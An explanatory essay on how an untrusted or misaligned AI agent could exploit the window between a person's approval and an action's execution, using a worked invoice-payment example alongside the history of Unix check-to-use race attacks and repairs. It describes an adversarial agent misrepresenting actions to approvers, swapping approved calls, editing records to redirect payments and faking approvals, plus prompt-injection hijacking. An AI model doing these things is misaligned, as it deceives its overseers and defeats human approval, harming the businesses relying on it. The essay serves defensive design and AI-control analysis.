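# Could an untrusted AI agent exploit the gap between human approval and execution?

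## What is an approval window, and how could an agent misuse one?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The model only produces output such as text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the values the tool needs, called arguments. For instance, a call to cancel an order names the cancelling tool and gives the order's number. Ordinary software around the model, called the *runtime* or *harness*, reads the request and runs the tool.

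Agents now take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, deleting files and emailing outsiders. Many products pause before such an action and ask a person to accept or refuse it. The *approval window* is the time between that person's decision and the execution of the action. It can last a fraction of a second, or hours if the action waits in a queue. During that time the action or its circumstances can change, and an agent working against its overseers might be able to cause the change.

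Pauses of this kind are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent products as they stood in April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Fifteen of them had *runtime approval*, where users accept or reject individual operations while the agent works. The only more common mechanism, found in 16 products, was settings that fix in advance which files, tools or networks the agent may touch. The survey also covered 59 academic papers, five of which dealt with runtime approval.

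The count is based on public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so it could miss mechanisms that companies haven't disclosed. It also counts products that offer the feature, and people probably review far fewer consequential actions than that count suggests, because many of these products let users click "always allow" or skip the prompt for work inside a sandbox (a restricted area where the agent may act freely). Most of the products request approval for one command at a time, though Devin requests it for a whole plan and later for the finished code. Some show the approver only "allow this action?", while others show the literal command or a full comparison of the old and new versions of a file.

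### Six steps, and who controls them

Suppose a company has an agent that handles its bills, and a supplier, Northgate Paper, has sent an invoice for £1,840. The agent may prepare payments, but a clerk has to approve them. The agent is the *proposer*, the clerk is the *approver*, and the component that releases a payment once it finds a valid approval is the *enforcement point*.

| Step | What happens to the payment | Who controls it |
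|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent writes a tool call to pay Northgate £1,840 | The agent |
| Display | Software turns the call into something the clerk can read | Whoever writes the text, which may be the agent |
| Decision | The clerk accepts or refuses | The clerk, unless the agent can answer in the clerk's place |
| Storage | The call and the approval wait | Anyone who can write to the place where they wait |
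| Release | The enforcement point looks for a valid approval | Whoever runs the enforcement point |
| Execution | The payment service moves the money | The payment service, using its records at that moment |

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, describes the same sequence from the programmer's side. When a tool call needs review, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. It returns the pending items and a *state*, which is a saved copy of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects each item, then resumes the run from that state. If the review might take time, the guide tells developers to convert the state into data they can store, and to resume later. A window of hours is therefore an intended use of the product, and the pending action is stored as data during that time.

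The developer also decides what the approver sees. OpenAI's sample program prints the name of the tool that needs approval, omits the number of the order it is about to cancel, and approves the action immediately. The program is a demonstration, not a recommended prompt, but a developer who copied it would show the approver almost nothing about the action. For cybersecurity work, the same guide advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action.

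How much of this sequence the agent can control depends on where each piece of software runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) defines an agent's *reach* as its memory, every tool it can invoke, every surface it reads or writes, the machine it runs on, and any credential stored there. The agent can manipulate any step inside its reach, even if the product's diagram suggests otherwise. If the agent asks "shall I pay this?" in a chat and waits for a "yes", it writes the question and can also write to the channel that carries the answer, so it could fake the "yes". If the question arrives on the clerk's phone but the agent supplied the wording, the agent can't fake the click, but it can still mislead the clerk about what the click approves. To prevent that too, the company needs *trusted rendering*, in which code the agent can't influence produces the text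 from the tool call itself.

An agent can also ask the wrong person for approval. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked live agents. One agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then double-checked. Both times, the person who confirmed was a non-owner who had requested the reset.

### Misrepresentation, substitution and changed state

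The payment to Northgate can go wrong in three quite different ways, even though the clerk clicks "approve" in all of them.

In *misrepresentation*, the clerk reads "Pay £1,840 to Northgate Paper" while the call waiting to run specifies a different account. The mismatch exists before the approval window opens, so nothing needs to change after the click, and a system that executes the call exactly as stored will still pay the wrong account. An agent can also misrepresent an action by omission, without stating anything false. For example, it might email a report as instructed but add a blind copy to an outside address, and mention only the intended recipient in the text shown for approval.

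In *substitution*, the clerk sees and approves the true payee and amount, but a different call replaces the approved one before execution. This is possible whenever the approval is less specific than the action. For example, an approval that means only "this run may continue" covers any payment the run contains when it continues. The remedy is *binding*, which makes the approval valid for only one exact action. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it.

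With *changed state*, the approved call runs unaltered, but the facts it depends on have changed. Suppose the call reads "pay the account on file for Northgate Paper", and somebody edits the supplier record between the approval and the payment. The money then goes to a different account. Or a colleague may have already paid the invoice by hand, which makes the approved payment a duplicate. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evaluation–execution gap, in which an approval that was valid when issued may stop authorizing the action once the relevant facts, evidence, policy or authority change. Binding the approval to the text of the call does not close the gap on its own, because that text stays the same.

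The three problems call for different comparisons, and a product that does two of them well can still pay the wrong account. To catch misrepresentation, a system has to compare the display with the stored call. To catch substitution, it has to compare the stored call with the one about to run. To catch changed state, it has to compare the world at execution with the world the clerk had in mind.

An "always allow" option makes it harder to compare what the user approved with what the agent executed. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering* (a different Wang from the survey's first author), points out that a user who grants permission for a pattern of commands does so before any particular command exists. There is then no single approved action to compare with the executed one, only a rule about which later actions are covered. The approval window for such a grant also has no natural end.

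### A condition for unsafe execution

In a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw, a program checks something that then changes before the program uses it, so the check no longer holds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten browser-using agents on web pages that change while the agent is planning. The paper states a formal condition for the flaw, and that condition applies to approvals with little alteration.

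Let s₁ be the state of the world at the check, here the state on which the clerk's decision rests, and s₂ the state when the action executes. For an action a, write Bind(a, s) for the concrete target that a refers to in state s. Executing a is unsafe if

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

Take a to be "pay £1,840 to the account on file for Northgate Paper". At the check, Bind gives Northgate's real account. After somebody edits the record it gives another one, both halves of the condition hold, and the payment is unsafe. If the edit had only corrected Northgate's phone number, the states would still differ but the target would be the same, and the payment could go ahead. A company's records rarely stand still for an hour, so the first half is nearly always true of a long window and the second half does the work. (Strictly, the second half implies the first: if Bind depends on nothing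 but the action and the state, its answer cannot change while both stay the same.)

Actions that spell out their targets are safer to approve than actions that refer to them indirectly. If a payment call contains the account number instead of "the account on file", an edit to the supplier record cannot redirect the payment. Not every action can be written this way. For example, "Delete everything in this folder" applies to whatever the folder holds when the command runs.

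The condition assumes a fixed action, so it covers changed state but not the other two failures. A fuller requirement is that the text the clerk reads correctly describes the stored action a, that the action that runs is a, and that Bind(a, s₁) = Bind(a, s₂).

Even that lets the duplicate payment through, because it goes to the right account for the right amount and Bind returns the same target both times. Wang uses a broader test that compares effects instead of targets. If c is the call and σ is the state of its environment when it runs, then E(c, σ), the set of everything the call does, must stay inside the set of effects that the approval permits. This catches the duplicate, provided the clerk's approval permits only the payment of an invoice that is still outstanding. However, somebody has to write down what each approval permits. Wang did this by hand for each scenario, which would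 be laborious for a company with thousands of different actions.

The timing of s₁ also matters, because the clerk decides from the display, which may be older than the click. If the request sat unread for an hour, its information was already an hour old when the approval window opened. A safeguard that checks only for changes made after the click would miss any made during that hour.

### Accidents, outsiders and the agent itself

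The choice of safeguards depends heavily on who edits the supplier record, which has not mattered until now. Bengio and colleagues define a *misaligned* AI as one that tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. *Untrusted* describes only the designer's assumptions about the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component without assuming or ruling out misalignment. It draws a comparison with an operating system, whose core must safely handle any request from a hostile program. AI control means designing safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them.

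A change between approval and execution can be accidental, as when Northgate switches banks and a colleague happens to update the record during that time. Wang studied accidental mismatches in coding agents, with no malicious model or hostile text involved. In one scenario, a developer approves a command that saves a set of code changes, but a script that the project runs automatically before every save adds an extra file. The approved command runs unchanged but saves more than its wording indicates.

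An outside attacker has a plan but can only influence the agent indirectly. In the threat model of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker controls a website that the agent visits, including the page's content, its scripts and the timing of its updates. The attacker doesn't control the agent, the model, its instructions or the machine it runs on, and must keep the page working normally for human visitors. The attacker can therefore prepare a trap in advance but has to work with whatever action the agent chooses.

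An *adversarial proposer*, an agent assumed to work against its approver, can plan the proposal and the later change together, which an accident or an outsider cannot do. Kodathala and colleagues assume an agent that chooses every tool call and every word of the accompanying explanation. It can also retry, replay anything it has seen, split a large action into small ones, open many sessions and try to swap arguments after approval. For example, it can word a payment so that the target depends on a record it is able to edit, describe the payment reassuringly, and choose when to act. If the clerk hesitates, it can withdraw the proposal and try again next week. Each of these acts may fall within its ordinary permissions, since maintaining supplier records could well be part of its job.

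The outsider and the adversarial proposer can overlap. Outsiders sometimes plant instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. An outsider who takes over the agent this way has its powers for as long as the takeover lasts. A hijacked agent and a misaligned one look the same at the enforcement point, but keeping hostile text away from the agent only helps against hijacking, because a misaligned model's own objectives are the problem.

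The assumption has limits. Kodathala and colleagues place the enforcement point's machine and the approver's phone outside the agent's control. An agent that also controlled those would have no use for an approval window. They also exclude the case where a person sees an accurate description of a harmful action and knowingly approves it. Whether current models would behave like an adversarial proposer is a separate, empirical question, and a designer can adopt the assumption without answering it. Planning for the worst agent also doesn't solve every milder problem. For example, Northgate can withdraw its invoice while the payment is waiting. No restriction on the agent will prevent this, so the paying company still needs a payment system that detects the withdrawal.

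## Can a check protect a later action if an adversary can act in between?

W. S. McPhee described this problem in operating systems in 1974, in an *IBM Systems Journal* article on the integrity of an IBM mainframe system. According to McPhee's definition, quoted by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, the flaw arises when several programs share a machine, a time interval separates a validity check from the operation that depends on it, and "the validity-check variables can deliberately be changed during this time interval", so that the system performs an invalid operation. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace the same flaw through two other security projects of the 1970s, both of which classed it among errors of timing or synchronization.

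The word "deliberately" matters in McPhee's definition. If the variables change only by accident, a designer can make problems rare by keeping the interval between check and action short. An adversary chooses when to make the change, so a short interval helps only if the adversary can't make the change within it. Between 2004 and 2009, computer scientists argued over whether an adversary could do this, using a small flaw in Unix as their test case. They produced a theorem, two defences, and attacks that defeated both defences.

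### How the Unix flaw works

Unix programs normally run with the permissions of the person who starts them, but some need more. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a printing program that runs with the administrator's powers because ordinary users can't write to the print queue. Those powers also let the program read every file on the machine, so before it prints a file, it must check whether the user has permission to read that file. Otherwise anyone could print anyone else's private files.

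Unix has had a system call for this purpose, *access*, since 1979. A system call is a request that a program makes to the core of the operating system. The program gives *access* a file name, and *access* returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, the program gives the same name to another call, *open*, and gets the file.

But a user can often make a file name point to a different file. If the user does so after access returns and before open runs, the program checks a harmless file but opens a protected one. The two calls together are not atomic, even though each one is. Borisov and colleagues explain that the result of access describes the file system at some recent moment and gives no information about its state when the program next acts. The manuals of two Unix systems even told programmers never to use access.

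"The account on file for Northgate Paper" is the same sort of label. Bind(a, s) is again the concrete target of action a in state s. The Unix attacker makes Bind return the permitted file during the check and the protected file when the program opens the file.

### Why more checking does not help

An obvious response is to check again. The program could check the name a second time after opening the file, or open the file twice and compare the results. Programmers widely believed that no such arrangement could work, but apparently nobody had stated the belief precisely or proved it. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, did both. (Borisov and colleagues reused the title for their reply a year later.) The theorem rests on three assumptions:

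- The program can learn whether the user has permission only by way of the file's name.
- No call that checks permission also returns, in the same atomic step, a fixed identifier of the file it checked.
- The attacker can win every race, meaning that it can always get a change in between two of the program's calls.

If all three hold, nobody can write a program that is secure against the flaw, however many calls it makes and in whatever order.

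The assumption about fixed identifiers is less obvious than the others. Once a program has opened a file, it holds a handle that stays attached to that file even if somebody repoints the name. But the program can't use the handle to find out whether the user had the right to open the file, because in Unix that right depends on the file and every folder along its path, and the path can change.

The proof treats the program as a string of letters. Write *a* for a call that checks permission and *o* for any other call. The attacker has two moves: *g* puts a good file, one the user may read, behind the name, and *b* puts a bad one there. Take a cautious program that checks, opens, checks again and opens again, which gives the string a o a o. An attacker who wins every race can fit its own moves in between:

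g a b o g a b o

Both checks find the good file and succeed. Both opens return the same bad file, so comparing the two opened files shows no difference. Against a program with n checks, the attacker succeeds by making the pair of moves g b once for each check. If the program can take several routes, each route is a separate string, and the attacker can handle each one separately. The program receives the same answers it would receive without an attack, so it cannot detect the attack.

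The proof assumes that the attacker wins every race. Dean and Hu describe this assumption as standard in analyses of race conditions, since a determined attacker can improve the odds and repeat the attempt millions of times. A weaker assumption would also be enough, because an attacker who controls the timing only some fraction of the time will still succeed eventually and needs to succeed only once.

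The argument extends beyond files. If no single atomic operation both checks a thing and acquires it, and the attacker can win races, then the attacker can put the good thing in place before every check and the bad thing in place before every other operation. Suppose a payment call names the supplier instead of the account, and the company's rule confirms that the supplier's account has passed verification but returns only "yes", not the account number. If the agent can edit the supplier record at any time, the check could pass ten times in a row and the company could still pay the wrong account.

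The theorem does not apply if a design breaks even one of its assumptions. For example, a version of open that applied the user's own permissions would check and acquire the file in one step. That requires changing the operating system, and Dean and Hu wanted a design that worked on existing Unix, so they tried to break the assumption that the attacker always wins.

### Fifteen races in a row

They first measured how hard it is to win one race, using an attack program they had carefully tuned to its victim's timing.

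| System | Hardware | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | One 500 MHz processor | 1,500,000 | 1 |
| FreeBSD | One 500 MHz processor | 1,000,000 | 14 |
| SunOS | One 40 MHz processor, early 1990s | 1,000,000 | 1,316 |
| Solaris | Two 300 MHz processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 |

On a single processor, programs take turns that last tens of milliseconds. A fast processor nearly always completes both calls within one turn, so the attacker rarely gets to act between them. The old 40 MHz machine does less in each turn, so a turn more often ends between the calls. With two processors, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a turn, and its success rate rises to nearly 12%.

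The defence makes the attacker win many races instead of one. The program calls access and open as usual, then repeats the pair k more times, confirming each time that open has returned the same file. To get through, the attacker needs the good file in place at all k + 1 checks and the same bad file in place at all k + 1 opens. That makes 2k + 2 calls with 2k + 1 gaps between them, and the attacker has to make a swap in every gap. If it wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, it succeeds with a probability of about

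p^(2k+1).

The program's work grows in proportion to k, while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially. Dean and Hu compare this to cryptography, where an attacker could in principle break any cipher by guessing the bits of the key, but a long enough key makes the chance of guessing them all negligible.

They suggested k = 7, which means an attacker must win fifteen races. At the worst rate in the table, p is about 0.12, so the chance of winning all fifteen is 0.12¹⁵, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. They put the chance below 10⁻¹⁵ because they rounded the highest rate down to one in ten. Even at the higher probability, an attacker would expect to wait on the order of a hundred thousand years, since a million attempts took tens of hours.

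All of this depends on p staying small. Dean and Hu knew that real races would not be independent, but thought that some variation between them would do little harm. They worried more about an attacker that synchronized with the program and so knew exactly when to make each swap. Then p would be close to 1, and so would p¹⁵. Their remedy was to add a random delay before each call to disrupt the attacker's synchronization.

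To test this, the researchers had to make the races easier, because they had never seen an attack succeed against even one extra round. They inserted pauses into the program to give the attacker an opening at every step. When the pauses were predictable, the attacker succeeded nearly every time, even against a moderately large number of extra rounds. When the pauses varied at random, the extra rounds reduced the attacker's success roughly as the formula predicts. On Linux, successes per 100,000 attempts fell from 99,992 with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one, 5,931 with three and 550 with five. In hindsight, the result with predictable pauses was more important, because it showed that repeating the check gives almost no protection against an attacker that can time its actions to match the checks.

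Dean and Hu also saw "substantial numbers of successes" in limited trials on files held on a network server. They did not pursue these because the results varied enormously with the load on the network, files on such servers are usually less critical to security, and they thought their colleagues would consider it antisocial to attack the file servers for days on end.

### What happened to the fifteen races

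A year later, Borisov and colleagues attacked the defence at its recommended setting of k = 7 and succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. They had found ways to lengthen the window and to tell when it was open. An attacker who can do both has time to make every swap, and random delays no longer help the defender because the attacker reacts to what the program does instead of guessing.

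The formula still held, but p was much higher. If the fifteen races are independent, winning 92% of trials requires a probability of about 0.994 per race, since 0.994¹⁵ is roughly 0.92. The highest rate in the 2004 measurements was 0.12. Those measurements were careful, but they covered only one attack program, so they could not put a limit on how well a better one would perform.

The attack still worked when the scheme used more than 100 rounds. Borisov and colleagues also built a stronger version of the defence, in which the program makes its calls in an unpredictable order, and defeated that too. With k = 100, their attack on the stronger version succeeded in 19% to 88% of trials, depending on the system. At 100 rounds, even the ordinary version was slower than a deterministic alternative. On Linux it took 393 microseconds, while opening the file through a helper process with only the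 user's permissions took 135.

New hardware can also change an attacker's odds of winning a race, even without a new attack technique. Wei (2006), in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, studied flaws in two text editors, vi and gedit. On a single-processor machine, the attack on vi had a success rate in the low single digits, in percent, for files under a megabyte. On a multiprocessor machine, it succeeded almost every time, even for one-byte files. The success rate against gedit rose from almost zero to 83%. The main reason was that the attacking program had a processor to itself and ran faster. A company that had measured the risk on its old machines and accepted it would have lost its protection when it upgraded to multiprocessors.

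In a note beside the 2004 paper in *Published Papers and Other Documents*, Alan Hu concedes that the scheme "has been beautifully and thoroughly demolished". He adds that the theory remains valid but relies on the attacker having a real chance of losing races.

### A defence that assumed a better-informed attacker

David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2005 attack, then helped design the next defence, which Tsafrir and colleagues published in 2008. The original defence repeated the race using calls that an attacker could slow down by extreme amounts. The new one still repeats the race, but it splits each check into small steps that take a short and fairly constant time and runs the race at every step, so the attacker no longer decides how long a race lasts.

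Tsafrir and colleagues also used a more demanding evaluation. They expected that an attacker might one day find a new way to synchronize with the defending program, so they had the program announce each step to the attacker just before taking it. They ran the experiment on five multiprocessor machines, trying 2,904 combinations of settings on each. On local files, the attacker's best chance of winning a round was nearly 6%.

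From there they calculated how long an attacker would need, on average, to win k rounds in a row. If a round lasts a time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, the expected time is

t / p^k.

On the most vulnerable machine, the expected time was a little more than a month for k = 7, two and a half years for k = 8 and 53 years for k = 9. Moving the files to a network server made some machines safer and others more vulnerable. For k = 9, the expected time on one machine fell to under ten months, while on the machine that had been most vulnerable it rose from 53 years to around a hundred billion years. Slowing the program down let the attacker win more often but reduced the number of attempts it could make per day.

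This is much stronger evidence than the 2004 paper had, since it doesn't depend on the attacker being badly informed. But it still depends on a measured p, and the result is extremely sensitive to that number. If a new technique let the attacker win half the rounds, and each round took a full second, the expected time for an attack to succeed at k = 9 would be 2⁹ seconds, or under nine minutes. Tsafrir and colleagues wrote that their evaluation was not a proof, and that it assumed attackers could not consistently slow the defender down. Hu thought their work was "probably the definitive word on this topic".

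Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) defeated it about a year later with an attack that worked on several versions of Unix, on machines with one processor or many. The same attack broke a quite different defence, published by Eugene Tsyrklevich and Bennet Yee in 2003. Their defence runs inside the core of the operating system, watches for programs that interfere between another program's check and its use, and suspends them. Cai and colleagues argue that any detector of this kind either needs a model of the programs it protects or gives imperfect protection. They advise programmers to use provably secure methods instead.

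Two defeats are a small sample, and both concern files on Unix. But both defences failed because their designers had estimated how often an attacker would win by measuring only the attackers they could think of. That method is poorly suited to an adversarial AI agent, because nobody can say with confidence how capable the next model will be.

### An hour instead of three microseconds

Research on AI agents has found the same gap between check and use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests for it in banking, travel and office tasks. Jiang and colleagues studied browser-using agents and describe the root cause in the theorem's terms, as the lack of an atomic way to check a page and act on it. Browsers treat the agent as another source of clicks and keystrokes, and human users have never needed an operation that does both atomically. These appear to be the only two dedicated studies so far. *The Balkanization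 of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists no others in its category for this flaw. In both studies, the agent is the victim of a change that someone else makes. For an agent that makes the change itself, the Unix results are probably the best guide, and most of the differences between Unix and AI agents favour the attacker.

The largest difference is how long the window lasts. Borisov and colleagues found that the access and open calls together took 3 microseconds on a Linux machine. A payment that waits an hour in a queue is exposed for more than a billion times as long. The Unix attackers needed ingenuity to lengthen the window and to find out when it was open. A proposer may need none, because the approver's working day lengthens the window and the proposer can tell when it opens, having made the request itself. If the proposer can write to the supplier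 record, it doesn't have to be fast, and p could be close to 1 on the first attempt.

That undermines the usual timing safeguards. A company might require every payment to run within a minute of approval. This would protect it against many accidents, since a colleague is unlikely to update Northgate's bank details in that minute. It would give much less protection against an agent, which can make a tool call in seconds and often run ordinary programs that act in milliseconds.

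A random delay between a single approval and a single payment makes the attack easier. The attacker needs to make only one change, which stays in place until the payment runs, and the delay gives it more time to make that change. Random delays helped in Dean and Hu's defense because the attacker there had to keep swapping files back and forth, and a delay could make it miss a swap.

A repeated check catches only changes in what it compares. Before releasing the money, the payment system could look up Northgate Paper again and confirm that it is still an approved supplier. That would catch a supplier that had been removed from the list, but not one whose account number had changed, because its name would still be on the list. To catch the changed account, the system has to compare the number it is about to pay with the number the clerk approved. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design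 for browser agents, compares the recipient and amount in this way as the request leaves the browser, on the ground that a check made only before the click can't protect what runs after it. The same applies to the stored tool call. If the approval refers to the call only by its place in a queue, an agent that can write to the queue could put a different call in that place, and checking the place again wouldn't reveal the change.

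The full scheme of repeated races would not transfer to payments, because it requires that both the check and the use can be repeated without side effects. Opening a file eight times is harmless, but repeating a £1,840 payment to see whether it always reaches the same account would send the money again each time. Repeating the check is also a problem, since a clerk who had to approve the same invoice eight times would probably stop reading it.

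Some differences favour the defender. A Unix attacker could fail a million times over a day or two without anyone noticing. An agent gets far fewer attempts, each one puts a request in front of a person, and a well-run company logs every edit to its supplier records. An agent that expected to be shut down after one failure might not try at all. But this advantage comes from detection, so it depends on somebody recognizing the edit as suspicious, and the money may be gone before anybody reads the log.

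It's better if the agent can't make the change at all. The theorem assumes an attacker who can put the good version or the bad version in place at will. An agent with no permission to edit supplier records, directly or through another tool, can't do that. Unlike a small p, a missing permission doesn't weaken when the attacker gets faster or has more time. But it's hard to know everything an action depends on. A payment may depend on one record, while a command to delete the contents of a folder depends on everyone who can put files there. Still, if the agent is the only threat, a payment that waits all weekend on a record the agent can't edit is safer than one that runs two seconds after approval on a record it can.

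## Which repairs for race conditions have lasted?

Engineers can't always remove the dangerous permission. Somebody has to maintain the supplier records, and a program that opens files for its users has to accept their requests. In such cases, engineers have tried to break one of the three assumptions behind Dean and Hu's impossibility theorem: that a program can check a file only through its name, that no single call both checks a file and returns a fixed identifier for it, and that the attacker can always make a change between two calls. Repairs that fully break an assumption have held up much better than the two defences that only made races harder to win. However, they protect only the code that uses them, and people keep finding old code that doesn't.

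### Holding the object instead of its name

A *file descriptor* is a handle that stays with an opened file, whatever happens to the file's name. Wick (2026) explains in *How Hard Is It To Open a File?* that a path such as "/home/anna/report" only describes a location. The file at that location may change before anybody uses it.

The user's own program can open a file with the user's permissions and pass the descriptor to a privileged program. A descriptor alone doesn't show whether the user may read the file, but one passed this way is evidence that the user had access, so the privileged program doesn't need to check a name. Wick advises never calling a privileged program with a path.

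Using file descriptors instead of paths is hard to do consistently. Every piece of code between the request and the file has to pass the descriptor along, and if one function turns it back into a path, the race returns. Many standard libraries accept only paths, so even a careful programmer can lose the protection by calling one. Tsafrir and colleagues also found that passing descriptors between programs had serious portability problems across versions of Unix.

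Wick maintains Flatpak, which runs Linux desktop applications in sandboxes. Its developers knew about these dangers and had helped create a library for avoiding them. But in April 2026 they had to repair a critical flaw that let any Flatpak application read and write every file on the host machine and run code there, according to Solar Designer (2026), *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078*. The program that starts applications accepted paths because its developers had written it for a trusted person typing commands. Later, another service let sandboxed applications call it. An approval queue could go wrong in the same way if developers wrote it for trusted staff and then let agents submit requests to it.

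The Flatpak advisory describes a flaw that involves a misleading link rather than a race, but the repair was the same as for a race. The developers replaced paths with file descriptors at every step from the request to the sandbox. This stopped Steam and some browser-based applications from launching, and the developers spent a few days fixing that.

A descriptor fixes which file a program will use, but the file's contents can still change. Similarly, if an approval identifies Northgate Paper by a permanent supplier number, nobody can pass off another supplier as Northgate, but an agent that can edit Northgate's record can still change the bank account listed there.

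### Checking and using in one step

The second assumption fails if one operation both checks the file and acquires it, as Dean and Hu's proposed version of *open* would have done. Linux later gained a related call, *openat2*, which its designer, Aleksa Sarai, proposed in 2019. *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019) describes earlier attempts at a safer call, dating from at least 2014.

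The calling program supplies a descriptor for a folder, a path from there, and a rule such as "never leave this folder" or "follow no links". The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies the rule to the whole path while it looks for the file, then returns a descriptor for the file. An older option refused links only in the last part of a path, so an attacker could put one earlier in the path. Cleaning up the path beforehand doesn't work because, as Sarai points out in *Securing Path Resolution*, someone can replace part of it with a link while the kernel is following it.

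The openat2 call checks where a file is, but not whether a particular user may read it, which Dean and Hu's program had to check. Any atomic operation protects only the conditions its designers included. A payment service might confirm that an account is open and send the money in one step, yet never check whether the account belongs to Northgate.

If the check has to come long before the use, a *version check* can connect them. Each record carries a number that increases with every edit. The program notes the number v₁ when it reads the record. Later it asks the database to make a change only if the current number v₂ is the same:

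write only if v₂ = v₁.

The database has to compare versions and write in one atomic step. Otherwise, an attacker could make an edit between the comparison and the write. The atomic step is why a version check can succeed where the repeated checks in Dean and Hu's theorem fail.

Similarly, openat2 returns an error if somebody moves a folder while the kernel is following certain kinds of path, and the program has to try again. Sarai also maintains runc, a program that Docker and Kubernetes use to start *containers*, which are isolated environments for running software. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) reports that runc at first gave up after 32 attempts, and that some companies saw containers fail to start on busy machines. The failure rate was about 3% in a deliberately harsh test, with all 16 cores of a laptop renaming files in a loop. After a change that allowed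 more retries, Sarai saw no failures in more than 50,000 tests.

Runc can retry easily because the computer repeats both the check and the use. For an approved payment, repeating the check means asking the clerk again. If the record changes in a fraction q of approval windows, independently each time, the payment needs 1/(1 − q) approvals on average, which is about 1.03 at q = 3% and 2 at q = 50%. An agent that edited the record in every window could block the payment forever, but it couldn't redirect it.

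The company also has to decide what the version number covers. If it covers the whole supplier record, correcting a phone number will cancel the payment. If it covers only the account number, harmless edits won't cancel the payment, but neither will a colleague marking the invoice as disputed.

A *transaction* makes several operations behave as one. In a database that fully isolates its transactions, the result is the same as if they had run one after another, so nobody can change a record between one transaction's check and its write. Databases have offered this for decades, but most file systems haven't. Researchers built some that did, and Microsoft added transactions to its main Windows file system but later discouraged developers from using them.

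Transactions work badly when they have to wait for a person. If the clerk took an hour to decide, the transaction would stay open that long, and either other people's edits would have to wait or the transaction would probably fail at the end. It makes more sense to let the clerk decide first, then run a short transaction that compares the current facts with the approved ones, marks the invoice as paid and creates the payment order. Even then, the database can undo only changes to its own records, so it can't recall money that a bank has already sent.

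### Copying the request out of the requester's reach

The other repairs target the third assumption, that an attacker can always make a change between the check and the use. Sometimes the attacker changes the request itself. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) studied wrappers, security add-ons that inspect a program's system calls before the kernel carries them out. A wrapper seems well placed to enforce rules because it intercepts every call and the program can't tamper with its code.

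But the program could tamper with what the wrapper was checking. Short values, such as numbers, were passed in the call itself, so the wrapper and the kernel received the same ones. Longer values, such as file names and network addresses, stayed in the program's own memory. The wrapper fetched and checked them, then the kernel fetched them again. Between the two fetches, another part of the same program could rewrite them.

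Watson successfully attacked all three wrapper systems in the study. One came with 23 wrappers for Unix, 16 of which had at least one flaw of this kind. The windows for attack lasted from about 5,000 processor cycles to more than 430,000, or roughly 1.6 to 134 microseconds on Watson's machine. They were longer in the system that handed its decisions to a separate program outside the kernel, but attacks on the other two also succeeded every time.

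In some of the attacks, the wrapper logged one command while the kernel ran another, which left a false record for investigators. An approval system could produce a false log in the same way if its logger and payment tool fetched the request separately from a place where the agent can write.

The remedy is to copy the request once into memory that the requester can't write, then check and use only that copy. Watson describes several attempts at this:

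- One system made the program's memory read-only during the call. Innocent programs could fail because they kept other data in the same block of memory, and Watson found flaws in how the system applied the protection.
- Another put copies in a reserved part of the program's own memory, but other threads of the program could still write there.
- A third kept the copies inside the kernel and changed the kernel's own routines to read them. This prevented later changes, but all the extra copying slowed the system down significantly.

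The third system's change to the kernel's routines was essential, because a private copy protects nothing if the wrapper checks it and the kernel then reads the original. For a payment, the clerk's display and the payment tool must both read the protected copy.

Watson distinguishes *syntactic* races, where the attacker changes the literal values in a request, from *semantic* races, where the attacker changes what those values refer to. A private copy of the request, however it is implemented, stops only the syntactic kind. For approvals, this means a copy can prevent the approved request from being replaced, but not the state it refers to from changing before execution.

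### Locking out anyone who could interfere

To deal with semantic races as well, Watson recommends moving security checks into the kernel and holding a lock on the relevant object from the check until the use. FreeBSD's security framework works this way. Another framework, used in NetBSD and Mac OS X, lets the kernel consult an ordinary program before it decides. Watson notes that the kernel then cannot hold some of the locks during the check. Human approval involves the same kind of consultation, but the answer may take much longer.

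Companies can hold some locks for that long. The payment system could freeze Northgate's bank details whenever a payment to Northgate is waiting. But if Northgate really changed banks, the update would have to wait. An agent could also freeze every supplier's details by proposing a payment to each. A time limit on the freeze would prevent that, but the freeze might then expire before the payment runs. The system would have to check that the freeze was still in force when it released the money.

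Another option is to suspend any program that might interfere with a check. Tsyrklevich and Yee's defence suspended programs that seemed to be interfering, but it had to recognize the interference first, which allowed Cai and colleagues to defeat it. A company could avoid that problem by pausing the agent whenever one of its proposals is waiting. The agent would lose a lot of working time, and the pause wouldn't stop a second agent or an edit that the first agent had already scheduled.

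### The runc flaws of 2025 and 2026

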